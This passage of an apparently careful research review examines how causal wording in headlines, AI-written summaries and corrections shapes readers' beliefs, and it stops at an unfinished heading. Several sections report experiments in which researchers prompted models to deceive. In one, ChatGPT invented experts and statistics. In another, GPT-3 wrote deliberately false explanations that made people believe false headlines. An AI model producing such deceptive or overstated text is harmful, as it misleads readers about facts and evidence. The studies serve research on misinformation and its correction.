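In a second experiment, Lassiter and Franke tested whether the phrase "associated with" can affect a decision. Participants imagined a colony in space that depended on a plant called xeliherb. They could grow it alone or add a second plant, ralocrop, which might raise the yield. Each person read one of four reports from the colony's science team.

| Version | What the science team reported |
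|---|---|
| Association | A high xeliherb yield is associated with the presence of ralocrop |
| Intervention | The yield was high whenever colonists grew ralocrop as well |
| Common cause | The association, plus the fact that ralocrop grows only on very fertile ground |
| Denied causation | The association, plus a statement that there is no evidence that growing ralocrop causes a better yield |

The researchers ran this with 198 people, then with 203 after adding a sentence about a possible cost of growing ralocrop. Neither run showed a clear difference between the association and the intervention in how many people chose to grow both plants. The denial made people less likely to grow both than the association did, but the difference was clear only in the run that mentioned a cost.

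These results are very imprecise. In the second run, the 95% interval for the odds of choosing both plants ranges from 59% lower after the intervention report than after the association report to two and a half times as high. For example, if 60% of people chose both after reading about the association, anywhere from 38% to 79% could have done so after reading about the intervention.

The study also had no group that read a plain causal claim, such as "ralocrop raises the yield", and no group that read nothing about ralocrop. Lassiter and Franke accept that just mentioning the plant may have made it seem worth growing. The scenario was invented, and participants earned the same whatever they chose. A science team advising a colony also has good reason to report only correlations that matter to the decision, which is less true of a news feed. If the result also held for headlines, a careful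 headline about coffee would change about as many people's habits as a causal one, so the causal verb would do little extra harm.

Experts' support for policies doesn't seem to depend on a causal verb either. In *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, psychology researchers each read one abstract with "predicts" and one with "causes". On average, they rated support for the recommended policy at 2.24 out of 5 with "predicts" and 2.07 with "causes", though more than a third thought both abstracts used explicitly causal language.

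### How a false story supports a useless ban

The experiments with money at stake come from two economists. Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, begin with a parent who hears that social media causes depression in teenagers. Suppose it is really the other way round, and depression makes teenagers use social media more. The two accounts can be drawn with arrows from causes to effects, in what researchers call a directed acyclic graph:

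- True diagram: ban → social media use ← depression
- False diagram: ban → social media use → depression

In the true diagram, no path leads from the ban to depression, so a ban would not reduce depression among teenagers. In the false one, the ban reduces social media use, which reduces depression. A headline that reverses the arrow between social media use and depression can therefore make a ban seem sensible even though it wouldn't work.

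Real data can seem to confirm the mistake. Imagine four equally common kinds of family. (The families are invented, but the pattern is the one in Charles and Kendall's main dataset.)

| Parents ban social media | Teenager's use | Teenager is depressed |
|---|---|---|
| No | Heavy | Yes |
| No | Heavy | No |
| Yes | Heavy | Yes |
| Yes | Light | No |

Half of the teenagers are depressed with a ban, and half without one. But a parent who believes the false diagram would reason like this:

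1. With a ban, half of teenagers are light users and half are heavy users. Without one, they are all heavy users.
2. None of the light users are depressed, but two thirds of the heavy users are.
3. With a ban, the risk of depression is therefore half of zero plus half of two thirds, which is one third.
4. Without a ban, the risk is two thirds, so a ban would halve it.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Step 3 wrongly applies the two-thirds rate to heavy users whose parents have banned social media, when all of those teenagers are depressed. The correct calculation multiplies P(use | ban) by P(depressed | use, ban) for each level of use, then adds the results. The parent uses P(depressed | use) instead of P(depressed | use, ban) because in the false diagram the ban affects depression only through use.

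### Paid choices

Charles and Kendall used colours and symbols to keep people's opinions about social media out of the experiment. Participants studied a table with the same pattern as the families above, but with a choice of blue or green instead of a choice to impose a ban or not. They then used a slider to set how often they would choose blue. A good outcome paid $1, and moving the slider away from 50% cost up to 17 cents. The colour made no difference to the outcome, so the best setting was 50%.

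Participants set the slider, read some advice and set it again. In one version of the advice, participants read that a certain symbol appeared only with blue, and that the outcome was always good when the symbol appeared. Both statements were true, but they suggested a false chain of causes like the one in the social media story. This version ended by recommending blue. Another described a different pattern and recommended green.

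Among 1,527 people online, the average setting was 18 percentage points higher after the blue story than after the green one. Results were similar among 103 university students in a laboratory. Anyone who fully believed the blue story and reasoned like the parent would have chosen 75%, but the average was lower.

The blue story also influenced choices when it was bad advice. In another version, green gave a good outcome two thirds of the time and blue only one third, so the best setting was 25%. After reading the blue story, many participants still chose blue more than half the time.

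The 18-point gap is between two opposing stories, so the effect of one story compared with none is smaller. People who started near 50% moved up about 10 points after the blue story. The average was 57% before anyone read advice, and Charles and Kendall think many participants had already inferred the false chain from the table.

The advice also told people what to do, which most headlines don't. A bare recommendation to choose blue more often worked nearly as well as the full story. Charles and Kendall attribute this to participants working out the story for themselves, but some may simply have followed instructions. When the researchers showed the blue story next to a table in which its pattern didn't exist, 47% of the online participants still moved at least slightly towards blue. The gap between the blue and green stories remained after the researchers excluded these people.

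Moving the slider from 50% to 60% also cost participants less than a cent, though an extreme setting cost a third of their expected earnings. The symbols were completely unfamiliar, so participants were more like people reading about an obscure chemical than people reading about coffee.

False causal stories could also spread from one participant to another. When Charles and Kendall asked new participants to study the tables and write advice for later ones, about half of the advice described a causal relationship that didn't exist. Around 15% closely matched the blue story, and people who received such advice also made mistakes. *Causal Narratives* (Kendall and Charles, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, explains that writers earned more when others rated their advice helpful, and had to win an auction for the right to share it. Writers of false causal stories sometimes bid more than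 writers of sound advice. Later participants rated stories with a causal chain as helpful more often than any other kind of advice. The writers had no reason to mislead anyone and apparently believed what they wrote.

### Summaries written to attract attention

Most publishers want readers to click and share, which could push writers towards stronger claims. Serra-Garcia (2026) tested the effect of such incentives in *The Attention-Information Trade-Off* by hiring 149 freelance writers to summarise research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. They produced 595 summaries, each with a headline and a short description.

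Every writer could earn a $5 bonus. Some would get it if a reader answered questions about the research correctly, others if a reader clicked for more information, and the rest if a reader thought their summary would be among the most shared.

The bonuses for clicks and sharing led writers to leave out details of the research and add material of their own, often to make the research seem relevant to the reader. The bonuses did not lead to more false statements, which included presenting a correlation as a cause. Summaries averaged 0.35 to 0.39 false statements each.

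Some of the additions were misleading. With the bonus for accuracy, 29% of summaries included an implication that the research didn't support, such as that readers should change their diet to reduce insomnia when the study had found only a correlation. With the bonus for sharing, about 41% did, though the difference was only marginally significant. Advice like this overstates causation even if the finding is worded as an association, so someone grading only the main verb would miss it.

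Serra-Garcia then gave the summaries to readers in several online experiments.

| What readers did | Bonus for accuracy | Bonus for clicks | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked for more information | 20% | 25% | 24% |
| Answered questions correctly from the summary alone | 57% | about 52% | about 50% |
| Picked a given summary as the one people would share most | 10% | 14% | 15% |
| Donated to wildlife conservation | 33% | 38% | 42% |
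| Donated to measles vaccination | 25% | 33% | 29% |

The clicks were real choices, but recruited participants made them from a list of eight summaries. The increase for the sharing bonus appeared in only one of the two click experiments. Those who clicked saw the abstract and press release while answering questions, and got roughly 80% right. At least three quarters of readers didn't click on a given summary, so the loss of detail affected them most.

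Participants in the sharing experiment guessed which summary would be shared the most, without sharing any themselves, and earned $1 if theirs was the most common guess. Serra-Garcia chose this measure to avoid spreading misleading summaries, but what people expect others to share may differ from what they would share themselves.

The donations involved real money, as each participant could keep 25 cents or give $1 to the charity. None of the differences was statistically significant. With 299 participants, each difference had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

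Another 501 people answered questions about what they would do. Four of the behaviours in the summaries, such as eating certain vegetables to prevent cancer, rested on early evidence and were not official medical advice. Even after reading summaries written for accuracy, 50% to 72% of readers thought that doctors officially recommended each behaviour. Summaries written for clicks raised a combined score for believing that the behaviours were recommended and intending to adopt them or encourage others to. The effects on the individual parts of the score were only marginally significant.

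Readers also said they were more willing to recommend a behaviour to friends and family when the summary included an unsupported implication. This result is the most relevant to causal overstatement, but it is a correlation and measures intentions rather than actual recommendations. Serra-Garcia randomised the writers' bonuses, not the implications, so other differences between the summaries could explain it.

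### The same task given to a language model

In early 2023, Serra-Garcia also had GPT-3.5 write 360 summaries from the same research materials. In place of a bonus, the prompt asked for text that would inform readers, make them want to read more, or be shared on social media.

The model stayed closer to its sources than the freelancers did. Its informative summaries averaged 0.15 false statements and 0.1 additions, compared with 0.35 and 0.8 for freelancers with the accuracy bonus. Readers answered 68% of questions correctly from the model's informative summaries and about 63% from the ones meant for sharing. Both figures are above the freelancers' best result of 57%, but the model and the freelancers had different groups of readers, so the comparison between them wasn't randomised.

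Asking the model for attention-getting summaries seemed to work. When readers chose among four summaries of the same article, they picked each informative one as likely to be shared most 18% of the time, and each one written to be shared 32% of the time. The effect on donations was unclear. Donation rates for the two kinds of summary were 38% and 37% for wildlife, and both were 27% for vaccination.

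On these measures, replacing the freelancers with GPT-3.5 would probably have left readers better informed, even if the publisher had asked for something shareable. But Serra-Garcia didn't report causal overstatements separately from other false statements, and GPT-3.5 is many generations behind current models.

### What people search for next

A headline can also influence what people look up afterwards. In *The Power of Framing*, Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025) asked 600 Americans to complete six rounds of typing a news search, picking one of three headlines and typing another search. A control group saw the top three results from Google News. In the other groups, the researchers favoured headlines with a particular frame, such as conflict, political strategy or a single event.

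People's next search usually resembled their previous one and, to a lesser extent, the headline they had picked. Poudel and colleagues attribute about 35% of the next search's direction to the headline. But people had chosen both the search and the headline, so a lasting interest in the topic could explain some of the resemblance. The comparisons between frames are more reliable because the researchers assigned the frames at random.

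After picking a headline, people who saw conflict or strategy headlines wrote follow-up searches that were less similar to it than the control group's were. The share of conflict headlines in the next set of results also rose 8.9 percentage points more in the conflict group than in the control group, though this was one of many comparisons and could be due to chance. Many of the effects were small, and they didn't build up over the six rounds.

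None of these frames used causal wording. A reader of "Coffee reduces the risk of depression" might search for how much to drink, while a reader of "Coffee linked to less depression" might search for whether coffee helps. The search results could reinforce the first reader's belief and challenge the second's, but Poudel's team didn't test this.

### Clicks on real headlines

Publishers often test headlines by randomly showing visitors different ones for the same story and counting the clicks. Comparisons without random assignment are a poor substitute. For the 50 features of language in *Correlational estimates of language effects are biased and directionally unpredictable*, such comparisons got the direction of the effect wrong 20% to 50% of the time, and 50% is no better than chance. Adjusting for differences between outlets didn't solve the problem.

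If a publisher's causal headlines get more clicks than its cautious ones, the causal verbs may not be the reason, and may even reduce clicks. The paper's abstract has no separate result for causal verbs.

Causal wording could plausibly raise or lower clicks. "Coffee reduces the risk of depression" sounds more useful than "Coffee linked to less depression", which could attract readers, but it also gives away the answer, which could leave them less reason to click. When Serra-Garcia paid writers for clicks, the writers got more clicks by leaving information out, without making more false claims. A headline such as "What daily coffee does to your mood" might therefore get more clicks than either of the other two.

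A publisher could test whether causal wording changes behavior by randomly showing visitors a headline with "linked to" or "reduces" above the same article about coffee. Clicks alone would be a poor measure of harm, because a causal headline can mislead people who scroll past it, while those who click may find the study's limits explained in the article. To measure the effect on habits, the publisher would have to contact both groups later, including visitors who never clicked, and ask how much coffee they now drink.

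## What remains after a causal claim is corrected

A claim can still affect people's reasoning after it has been corrected or retracted, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. For example, a news site might run the headline "Daily coffee reduces the risk of depression", then publish a correction because the survey showed only an association. Some readers will remember the correction and still credit coffee when a friend cheers up.

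Most experiments on the effect use invented stories about fires, thefts and accidents, so they are only indirectly relevant to AI-written headlines about research. Of two that are more directly relevant, one tests a correction of a news story that reported a correlation as a cause, and the other tests a correction of text written by ChatGPT.

### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment uses a story about a fire in a warehouse. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated a well-known version by the psychologists Johnson and Seifert. Participants read 15 short messages, one at a time, and can't go back:

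1. The first five messages report the fire and give general details.
2. Message 6 implies that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders played a part.
3. Message 13 retracts this, because no such materials were there.
4. After the last message, participants answer inference questions, such as what could have caused the fumes or why the fire spread so quickly.

Researchers count the answers that blame the paint or gas. An answer such as "there were a lot of flammable things in the shop" doesn't count, since it could refer to the paper in the warehouse.

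A full experiment needs two comparison groups, one that reads about the paint but never sees a retraction and one that never reads about the paint. In an invented example, the uncorrected group blames the paint four times on average, the corrected group twice, and the group that never read about it once. The retraction has removed two references, but the corrected group still makes one more than the group that never read about the paint. Without that last group, a researcher couldn't tell how many of the remaining references came from the claim and how many from ordinary guesses about fires.

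Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021) report in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* that about 30% of participants in an early version still relied on the paint after the retraction. Of those people, 97% correctly recalled the retraction. In Johnson and Seifert's version, more than 90% mentioned the paint or gas at least once. Connor Desai and Reimers found that a retraction clearly reduced these mentions among 78 Americans online, but they had no group that never read about the paint, so they couldn't measure how much of its influence remained.

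A claim doesn't always keep influencing readers after it is corrected. In *Did he or didn't he?*, researchers retracted a damaging claim about a person in three experiments. They found a small continued influence on readers' impressions in one experiment and none in the other two.

### Two explanations

One explanation is that readers understand an event as a chain of causes and effects, so a retraction that rules out paint as the cause of the fire leaves the fire unexplained. They may prefer a discredited cause to none. If so, a replacement cause such as arson should make them much less likely to keep relying on the paint, and they should find causes harder to discard than side details, even straight after reading.

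The other explanation is that readers store both the claim and the retraction, but the claim comes to mind quickly because it is familiar, while retrieving the retraction takes effort. If so, the claim should regain influence as memory of the retraction fades. A correction that repeats the claim could help by linking the claim to its retraction in memory, or do harm by making the claim more familiar.

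The 97% figure rules out simple forgetting but not retrieval failure, because someone can recall a retraction when asked about it and still not think of it when explaining the fumes.

Later evidence fits the retrieval account fairly well. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that followed people for a month after correcting false statements. Belief in the statements returned more among people who didn't remember the corrections. This is a correlation, so those people may have differed in other ways. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 74 students as they read about events and their causes. Students put more effort into reading text that retracted a cause, but read faster when it also reminded them of the original claim.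 Wong and colleagues think the reminder made it easier to connect the retraction to the claim.

Both explanations can be right. A reader might keep the paint in mind because nothing has replaced it, and a week later recall it more easily than the retraction.

### Replacing one cause with another

Kan and colleagues tested replacements in three experiments and included both comparison groups. In the first experiment, students read that the passengers in a minibus accident were elderly. Some then read only that the police had corrected the information about the passengers. Across six questions, these students referred to elderly passengers 2.8 times on average, about as often as students who saw no correction. The average was 0.8 for students who read a correction that named the error, and 0.2 for those who also read that the passengers were schoolchildren.

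The third experiment compared correcting a cause with correcting a less central detail. In the story, clogged dryer vents caused a fire at a laundromat, and the fire's spread involved a paint store. Some of the 148 participants read a correction about the cause, and others read one about the spread. The questions were multiple choice, and participants could choose more than one answer.

| What participants read | Answers that included the vents (cause) | Answers that included the paint store (spread) |
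|---|---|---|
| Never read the claim | 62% | 12% |
| Claim, no correction | 87% | 37% |
| Vague correction, no replacement | 79% | 35% |
| Specific correction, no replacement | 74% | 12% |
| Vague correction with replacement | 56% | 14% |
| Specific correction with replacement | 62% | 15% |

Without a replacement, readers avoided the vents in only 24% of their answers but avoided the paint store in 77%. However, people who had never read about the vents still chose them in 62% of answers, presumably because clogged vents are a plausible cause and were shown on the screen as an option. The gap between the vents and the paint store therefore may not mean that causes are much harder to remove.

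The difference from that first row is a fairer measure. Reading the uncorrected claim raised the figure by 25 points in both columns. A specific correction without a replacement removed all 25 points for the paint store but only 13 for the vents, leaving 12. When the correction also gave faulty wiring as the cause, the figure for the vents fell to 62%, the same as for people who had never read the claim. The gap account predicts this pattern, but each correction group had only 17 to 20 people, and the remaining 12 points could be due to chance.

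This approach is hard to apply to the coffee headline. A fire investigator can name arson as the cause of a fire, but the survey doesn't show why coffee drinkers had less depression, so a correction can only offer possible explanations, such as reverse causation or confounding.

The original claim may also be true. The retraction in the warehouse story establishes that there was no paint, but a correction to the coffee headline would show only that the survey didn't support the headline's claim. A reader who still suspects that coffee helps may be right.

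### Correcting a correlation reported as a cause

Irving, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Statistical Misinformation About Scientific Findings in the Media*, adapted the warehouse method to this error. They recruited 129 people through email and social media without selecting for expertise, though nearly 80% had a degree. Everyone read an invented news story about television and mental decline, presented in ten messages. In the fourth, they read that more than 3.5 hours of television a day "causes an increased rate in cognitive decline".

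In the ninth message, 66 people read that the study's lead author was unavailable for comment. The other 63 read a correction from a credible source, the lead author, who explained that the media had misrepresented the results and that the study had found only a correlation. The correction also offered two alternative explanations, that mental decline might lead people to watch more television or that a third factor such as age might play a role.

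Participants then answered questions in their own words. The researchers coded five of the answers as causal, correlational or neither, without knowing who had read the correction.

| Average number of answers out of five | No correction | Correction | Standardised effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1.50 | 0.78 | 0.64 (0.28 to 0.99) |
| Correlational | 0.18 | 1.05 | 1.27 (0.90 to 1.66) |

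The correction cut causal answers by about half. If one person who had read the correction and one who had not were picked at random, the one who had read it would give fewer causal answers 68% of the time and more correlational answers 82% of the time. Neither trust in science nor time spent watching television detectably changed how well the correction worked.

In both groups, the coders put more than 60% of answers in neither category. They treated "linked", "related" and "associated" as ambiguous, which is sensible because many readers take those words to imply a cause. Coding two of the questions more leniently gave similar results.

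The 0.78 causal answers that remained look like a lingering effect of the causal claim, and Irving and colleagues think the claim did continue to have some influence. But they couldn't measure that influence because they had no group that never read the claim. They didn't include one because a story about the finding would have to imply either causation or correlation, and a story with no finding would make little sense.

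Comparison with a version that used associational wording from the start would have shown whether a corrected headline leaves readers as well informed as a careful one. Some readers of the careful version would presumably have given causal answers too, as most of Gershman and Ullman's participants did with sentences about risk, so the true residue could be well below 0.78. One question was also why binge-watching is "seen as bad", and a reader could mention harm to the mind without believing in it.

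The experiment tested the correction under favorable conditions. Everyone had the chance to read it, it came five messages after the claim, and the questions followed immediately. One question was whether the results allowed the conclusion that television causes mental decline, which the correction had just answered.

The questions were also about what followed from the story, not what participants believed. Some people gave their own opinion anyway, and several seemed to understand that the study had found only a correlation but still believed that television was the cause. The graduates in Isch's study showed a similar split when they read a methodological note alongside the claim. The correction clearly improved people's account of the study, but the experiment can't show how much it changed their beliefs about television.

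### The dispute over corrections of science claims

The average effect of corrections differs widely between meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. A 2017 meta-analysis estimated the effect of correcting misinformation at 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations. In 2023, two of its authors, Chan and Albarracin, published another on science misinformation alone and concluded that attempts to debunk it were, on average, unsuccessful. They first reported an average effect of 0.19, then revised it to 0.11, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.26, after fixing some coding mistakes.

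Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objected that this average combined two different measures. Some studies measured how far a correction reduced belief, recorded as a positive number. Others measured how much belief remained compared with people who had never seen the claim, recorded as a negative number. Simmons compared this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five still to go gives zero, even though the dieter lost weight.

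Simmons separated the correction effect (0.48) from the remaining belief (−0.39). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues made the same objection in October 2025 in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They reported that about a third of the papers they checked had cited the 2023 result as evidence that such corrections do little or nothing.

Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, replied that they had never suggested corrections had no effect. They had pooled the results mainly to study what makes corrections work better or worse, and only 28% of the experiments had measured both outcomes. They found that only six of the same 52 papers had described corrections as ineffective, while Butler had counted 18. They estimated the correction effect at 0.39 (interval 0.28 to 0.50).

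The critics are right about the average, because a correction that removed exactly half of a claim's influence would score zero on it. *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, by Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), reproduced the main result from the original data and code. This confirms the calculation but doesn't resolve the dispute over how to interpret the result.

But as Chan and Albarracin correctly note, the pattern of results suggests that researchers are less likely to publish experiments in which a correction failed, so an effect of 0.39 may be too high. Simmons also warns against citing any of these averages, including the recalculated ones, because the studies tested very different things. Irving's 0.64 comes from a single small study, but it is better evidence about correcting causal overstatements because that study corrected one.

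### How long a correction lasts

Corrections weaken within a week. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, gave 604 Americans news reports about events such as a car crash or delayed flights. Some reports gave a cause and later withdrew it without offering another. The correction reduced reliance on the withdrawn cause by 0.89 standard deviations among people who answered questions straight away, but by only 0.39 among those who answered a week later.

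The uncorrected claims had also lost some of their influence by then. Straight after reading, people relied more on a withdrawn cause if they had first read it as fact than if they had read only the correction (a difference of 0.37). After a week the difference was 0.11 and no longer statistically significant. People had forgotten much of the reports, so the claim and the correction may have faded from memory together. The claim in a single headline might also fade, unless other outlets keep repeating it.

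Reminders may help. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) varied the delay after a correction and found that simple "accuracy reminders" made the correction's effects last significantly longer.

Doubt about a claim can fade even when it didn't come from a correction. *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025) describes five studies by Zhou and colleagues on headlines that open with words such as "Shocking!". Some of the 503 people in the first study read "Shocking! Smoking may bring lower back pain", and others read the same headline without "Shocking!". The sensational version was less convincing at first. When the researchers showed everyone the plain version 54 days later, people who had seen "Shocking!" believed the claim more than they had the first time. In later studies, belief also recovered after two weeks.

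Psychologists call this a sleeper effect, in which people remember a message but forget why they doubted it. The simplest version of that idea doesn't easily explain one of the five studies, where belief recovered even when the researchers reminded people of the sensational wording.

So a reader who dismisses a sensational AI-written headline about coffee may come to believe it later. But the claims in these studies were true, so readers were losing unnecessary doubts. All the participants were Chinese, and all the headlines were about health. Petrova suggests that warning labels might also lose their effect over time, but the studies didn't test labels.

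### Whether corrections backfire

Researchers have worried that correcting a claim could strengthen belief in it. An editor correcting the coffee headline has to mention coffee and depression again, which makes the claim more familiar, and people tend to find familiar claims more believable. The risk would seem greatest for people who missed the original headline and first see the claim in the correction.

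Prike's team tested that case. In the first of three experiments, 276 people read reports such as one about a footballer whose club had dropped him from a match. Some versions included a statement that a failed drug test was not the reason, though nothing earlier had suggested it was. People who read this denial were not significantly more likely to blame drugs than people who read nothing about a test. The team also found no backfire in the second experiment, either immediately or after a week.

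For the third experiment, the researchers chose stories in which readers would distrust the correction, and the evidence was mixed. A football club has an obvious motive to deny a failed drug test. A news site that corrects a health headline has less reason to mislead readers, but they might be more suspicious of a correction from a company that sells coffee or one that has just lost a lawsuit.

Wahlheim and colleagues and *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* both report that other attempts to find a familiarity backfire have mostly failed. Repeating the error usually makes a correction work better. An editor should therefore write "We reported that coffee reduces the risk of depression, but the survey found only an association" rather than "This headline has been updated", which may leave readers unsure what to stop believing.

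### Correcting text written by ChatGPT

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,223 Americans. They used ChatGPT to write articles supporting trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. For the second experiment, they had it invent experts and statistics, including a 30% rise in innovation from tax incentives. Readers then rated statements about whether such policies work, which is closer to measuring belief than Irving's questions were.

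The article influenced readers about equally whether the byline named ChatGPT or a person. This is some reason to expect that findings about correcting human-written text also apply to AI-written text.

In the first experiment, some readers saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." It made no detectable difference. In the second, some readers saw a warning about how AI can invent evidence before the article, a correction after it, or both. The correction stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and gave the main criticisms of the theory.

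The warning alone didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. The correction alone significantly reduced it, by 0.36 standard deviations, but some measurable influence remained. When readers received both, their answers were no longer significantly different from those of people who had never read the article.

The paper's claim that the combination entirely eliminated the article's influence is too strong. A rough calculation from its test statistics suggests that the correction alone removed a little over 40% of that influence and the combination removed about three quarters. With roughly 100 people in each group, the remaining quarter could be chance or a real effect.

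These articles are also very different from a headline that changes "linked to" to "reduces". The researchers asked for deceptive articles and edited them for clarity, and their correction didn't address each false argument. Correcting a single causal verb might work better because the correction is more specific, or worse because readers see less wrong with the original.

### Reaching the people who saw the headline

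In almost all these experiments, everyone in the correction group received the correction. Outside the laboratory, many people who see the headline never see the correction. Suppose Irving's correction would halve the causal answers of anyone who read it, but only one in ten readers of the original headline (an invented figure) do. Causal answers would then fall by about 5% across the whole audience, and even a perfect correction could reduce them by only 10%.

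Someone who scrolled past the coffee headline has no reason to return to the article, so a correction at the bottom or a replacement headline will mostly reach new readers. If a platform's own model wrote the headline, as in Google Discover, the publisher may not know which wording people saw. When a chatbot overstates a finding in a private conversation, the user may be the only person who could notice the mistake.

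*When Generated Information Returns* (2026) studies how AI systems can retrieve text that models wrote earlier and use it in new answers. An overstated summary could therefore keep circulating after the publisher has corrected the original.

Corrections posted by other readers seem to do little. *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation* (2025) tested them in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom and found small effects. Adding a link to a fact-check didn't help much. Walter and colleagues likewise concluded in a 2020 meta-analysis, quoted in Chan and Albarracin's reply, that the effects of fact-checking become negligible as experiments become more like real life.

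A platform that records which accounts it showed a headline to could send them the correction. It could also show the correction to everyone. Prike's results suggest that this would do little harm to people who missed the original, provided they trusted the correction.

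## What experiments on AI-written persuasion add

In most of the experiments so far, readers saw text written by people, and a language model's headlines might affect them differently. To find out, researchers could have a model and a journalist write headlines for the same correlational studies, show each reader one version at random, and then ask the reader what would happen if people changed their behaviour. A brief search found no experiment that does this. Carro and colleagues graded the causal wording of model-written headlines but didn't test them on readers.

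Researchers have tested other kinds of AI-written text on readers, including news, history summaries, propaganda and conversations. These experiments are indirect evidence about headlines, and in many the researchers wanted the model to persuade or deceive.

*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), which tested partisan news reworded by a model, comes closest to a headline test. In the first of its two experiments, replacing emotive words with milder synonyms had no detectable effect on conservative readers. More thorough reframing made people more receptive to news from the other political side. The researchers measured trust and openness, not belief in a causal claim. A milder synonym also affects a headline's tone more than its meaning, whereas replacing "linked to" with "reduces" changes what the headline claims.

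Using models in place of human readers would be cheaper, but the results would be unreliable. In the same study, simulated readers reacted much more strongly than real ones on some measures, such as how biased the news seemed. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared 391 British participants with models that imitated each of them individually. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. They also couldn't reproduce people's starting opinions, which probably matter a great deal to how a headline affects a reader.

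*Which works better*, an entry in the ISRCTN registry of clinical trials, describes a trial in which participants read human-drafted or AI-drafted summaries of medical reviews. But healthcare experts correct the AI drafts in up to three rounds, so the trial can't show what happens when nobody checks the model's wording.

### History summaries with different framing

Causal overstatement can mislead readers even when every number in a story is correct. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with historical summaries in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They kept the summaries factually accurate and varied the framing.

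The 1,912 American participants read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Some read text from Wikipedia, and the rest read summaries by GPT-4o, which came in three versions. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it typically liberal or conservative survey answers to treat as its own opinions.

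Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Standardised difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

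All three differences were statistically significant but small. A randomly chosen reader of the default summary would give a more liberal answer than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54 times in 100. Shu and colleagues describe this as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one. That overstates a difference of a tenth of a point, because the two averages happen to fall on either side of 3.5.

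The result for the default summary is also less certain than the others. When the researchers analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summary had no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis gave moderate support for there being no effect. The liberal framing shifted all three groups, while the conservative framing clearly shifted only conservatives.

The experiment had no control group that read nothing, so the Wikipedia text may have changed readers' views too. That doesn't matter much for someone who would otherwise have read Wikipedia.

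Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, also tested readers' memory of the same summaries. People answered more factual questions correctly after reading the AI versions than after reading Wikipedia (a standardised effect of 0.48). The politically slanted versions improved recall too. A model can therefore help readers learn more facts while also shifting their opinions, and a study needs to measure both to detect this.

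The researchers deliberately chose little-known events. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell says that well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have shown no effect, because many people already have firm views on them. The same is probably true of headlines on familiar subjects. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to headlines, though, because a summary several paragraphs long gives a model many more chances to frame a subject than one verb does. Whether strikes are appropriate is also partly a question of values, unlike whether coffee prevents depression.

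### Explanations beside headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 participants judged news headlines that an AI system commented on but did not write. Each participant rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw the AI system's verdict and could change their answer. Around half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw an explanation.

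One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation called this true and described a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities.

| Wrong feedback | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 0.71 points higher | 1.72 points lower |
| Further effect of the explanation | 0.32 points higher | 0.72 points lower |

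The verdict had a little over 40% more effect with the explanation than without it. In Myint's smoking quiz, an explanation affected how people judged a study, and here it also affected how much they believed the claim itself.

Explanations were less persuasive when their reasoning didn't support the verdict. For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower after logically invalid explanations than after valid ones. The difference was not significant for true headlines.

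Danry and colleagues also concluded that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings more after reading the deceptive ones. Some of this difference may come from the rating scale, since someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point but down by three.

The explanations were also better than a model's unedited output. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports that GPT-3 wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines, and the researchers kept the best pairs for 28 of them. In this version, a second group rated trivia, and one of the examples is wrong. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive,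 but flight recorders are bright orange.

A model can mislead people about headlines even when it isn't meant to deceive them. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that ChatGPT's fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, in an experiment with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines.

These headlines were either true or false, and participants had to decide which. A causal overstatement is harder to spot because part of it is correct, and people scrolling through a news feed are not asked to check what they read.

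### Tweets and propaganda articles

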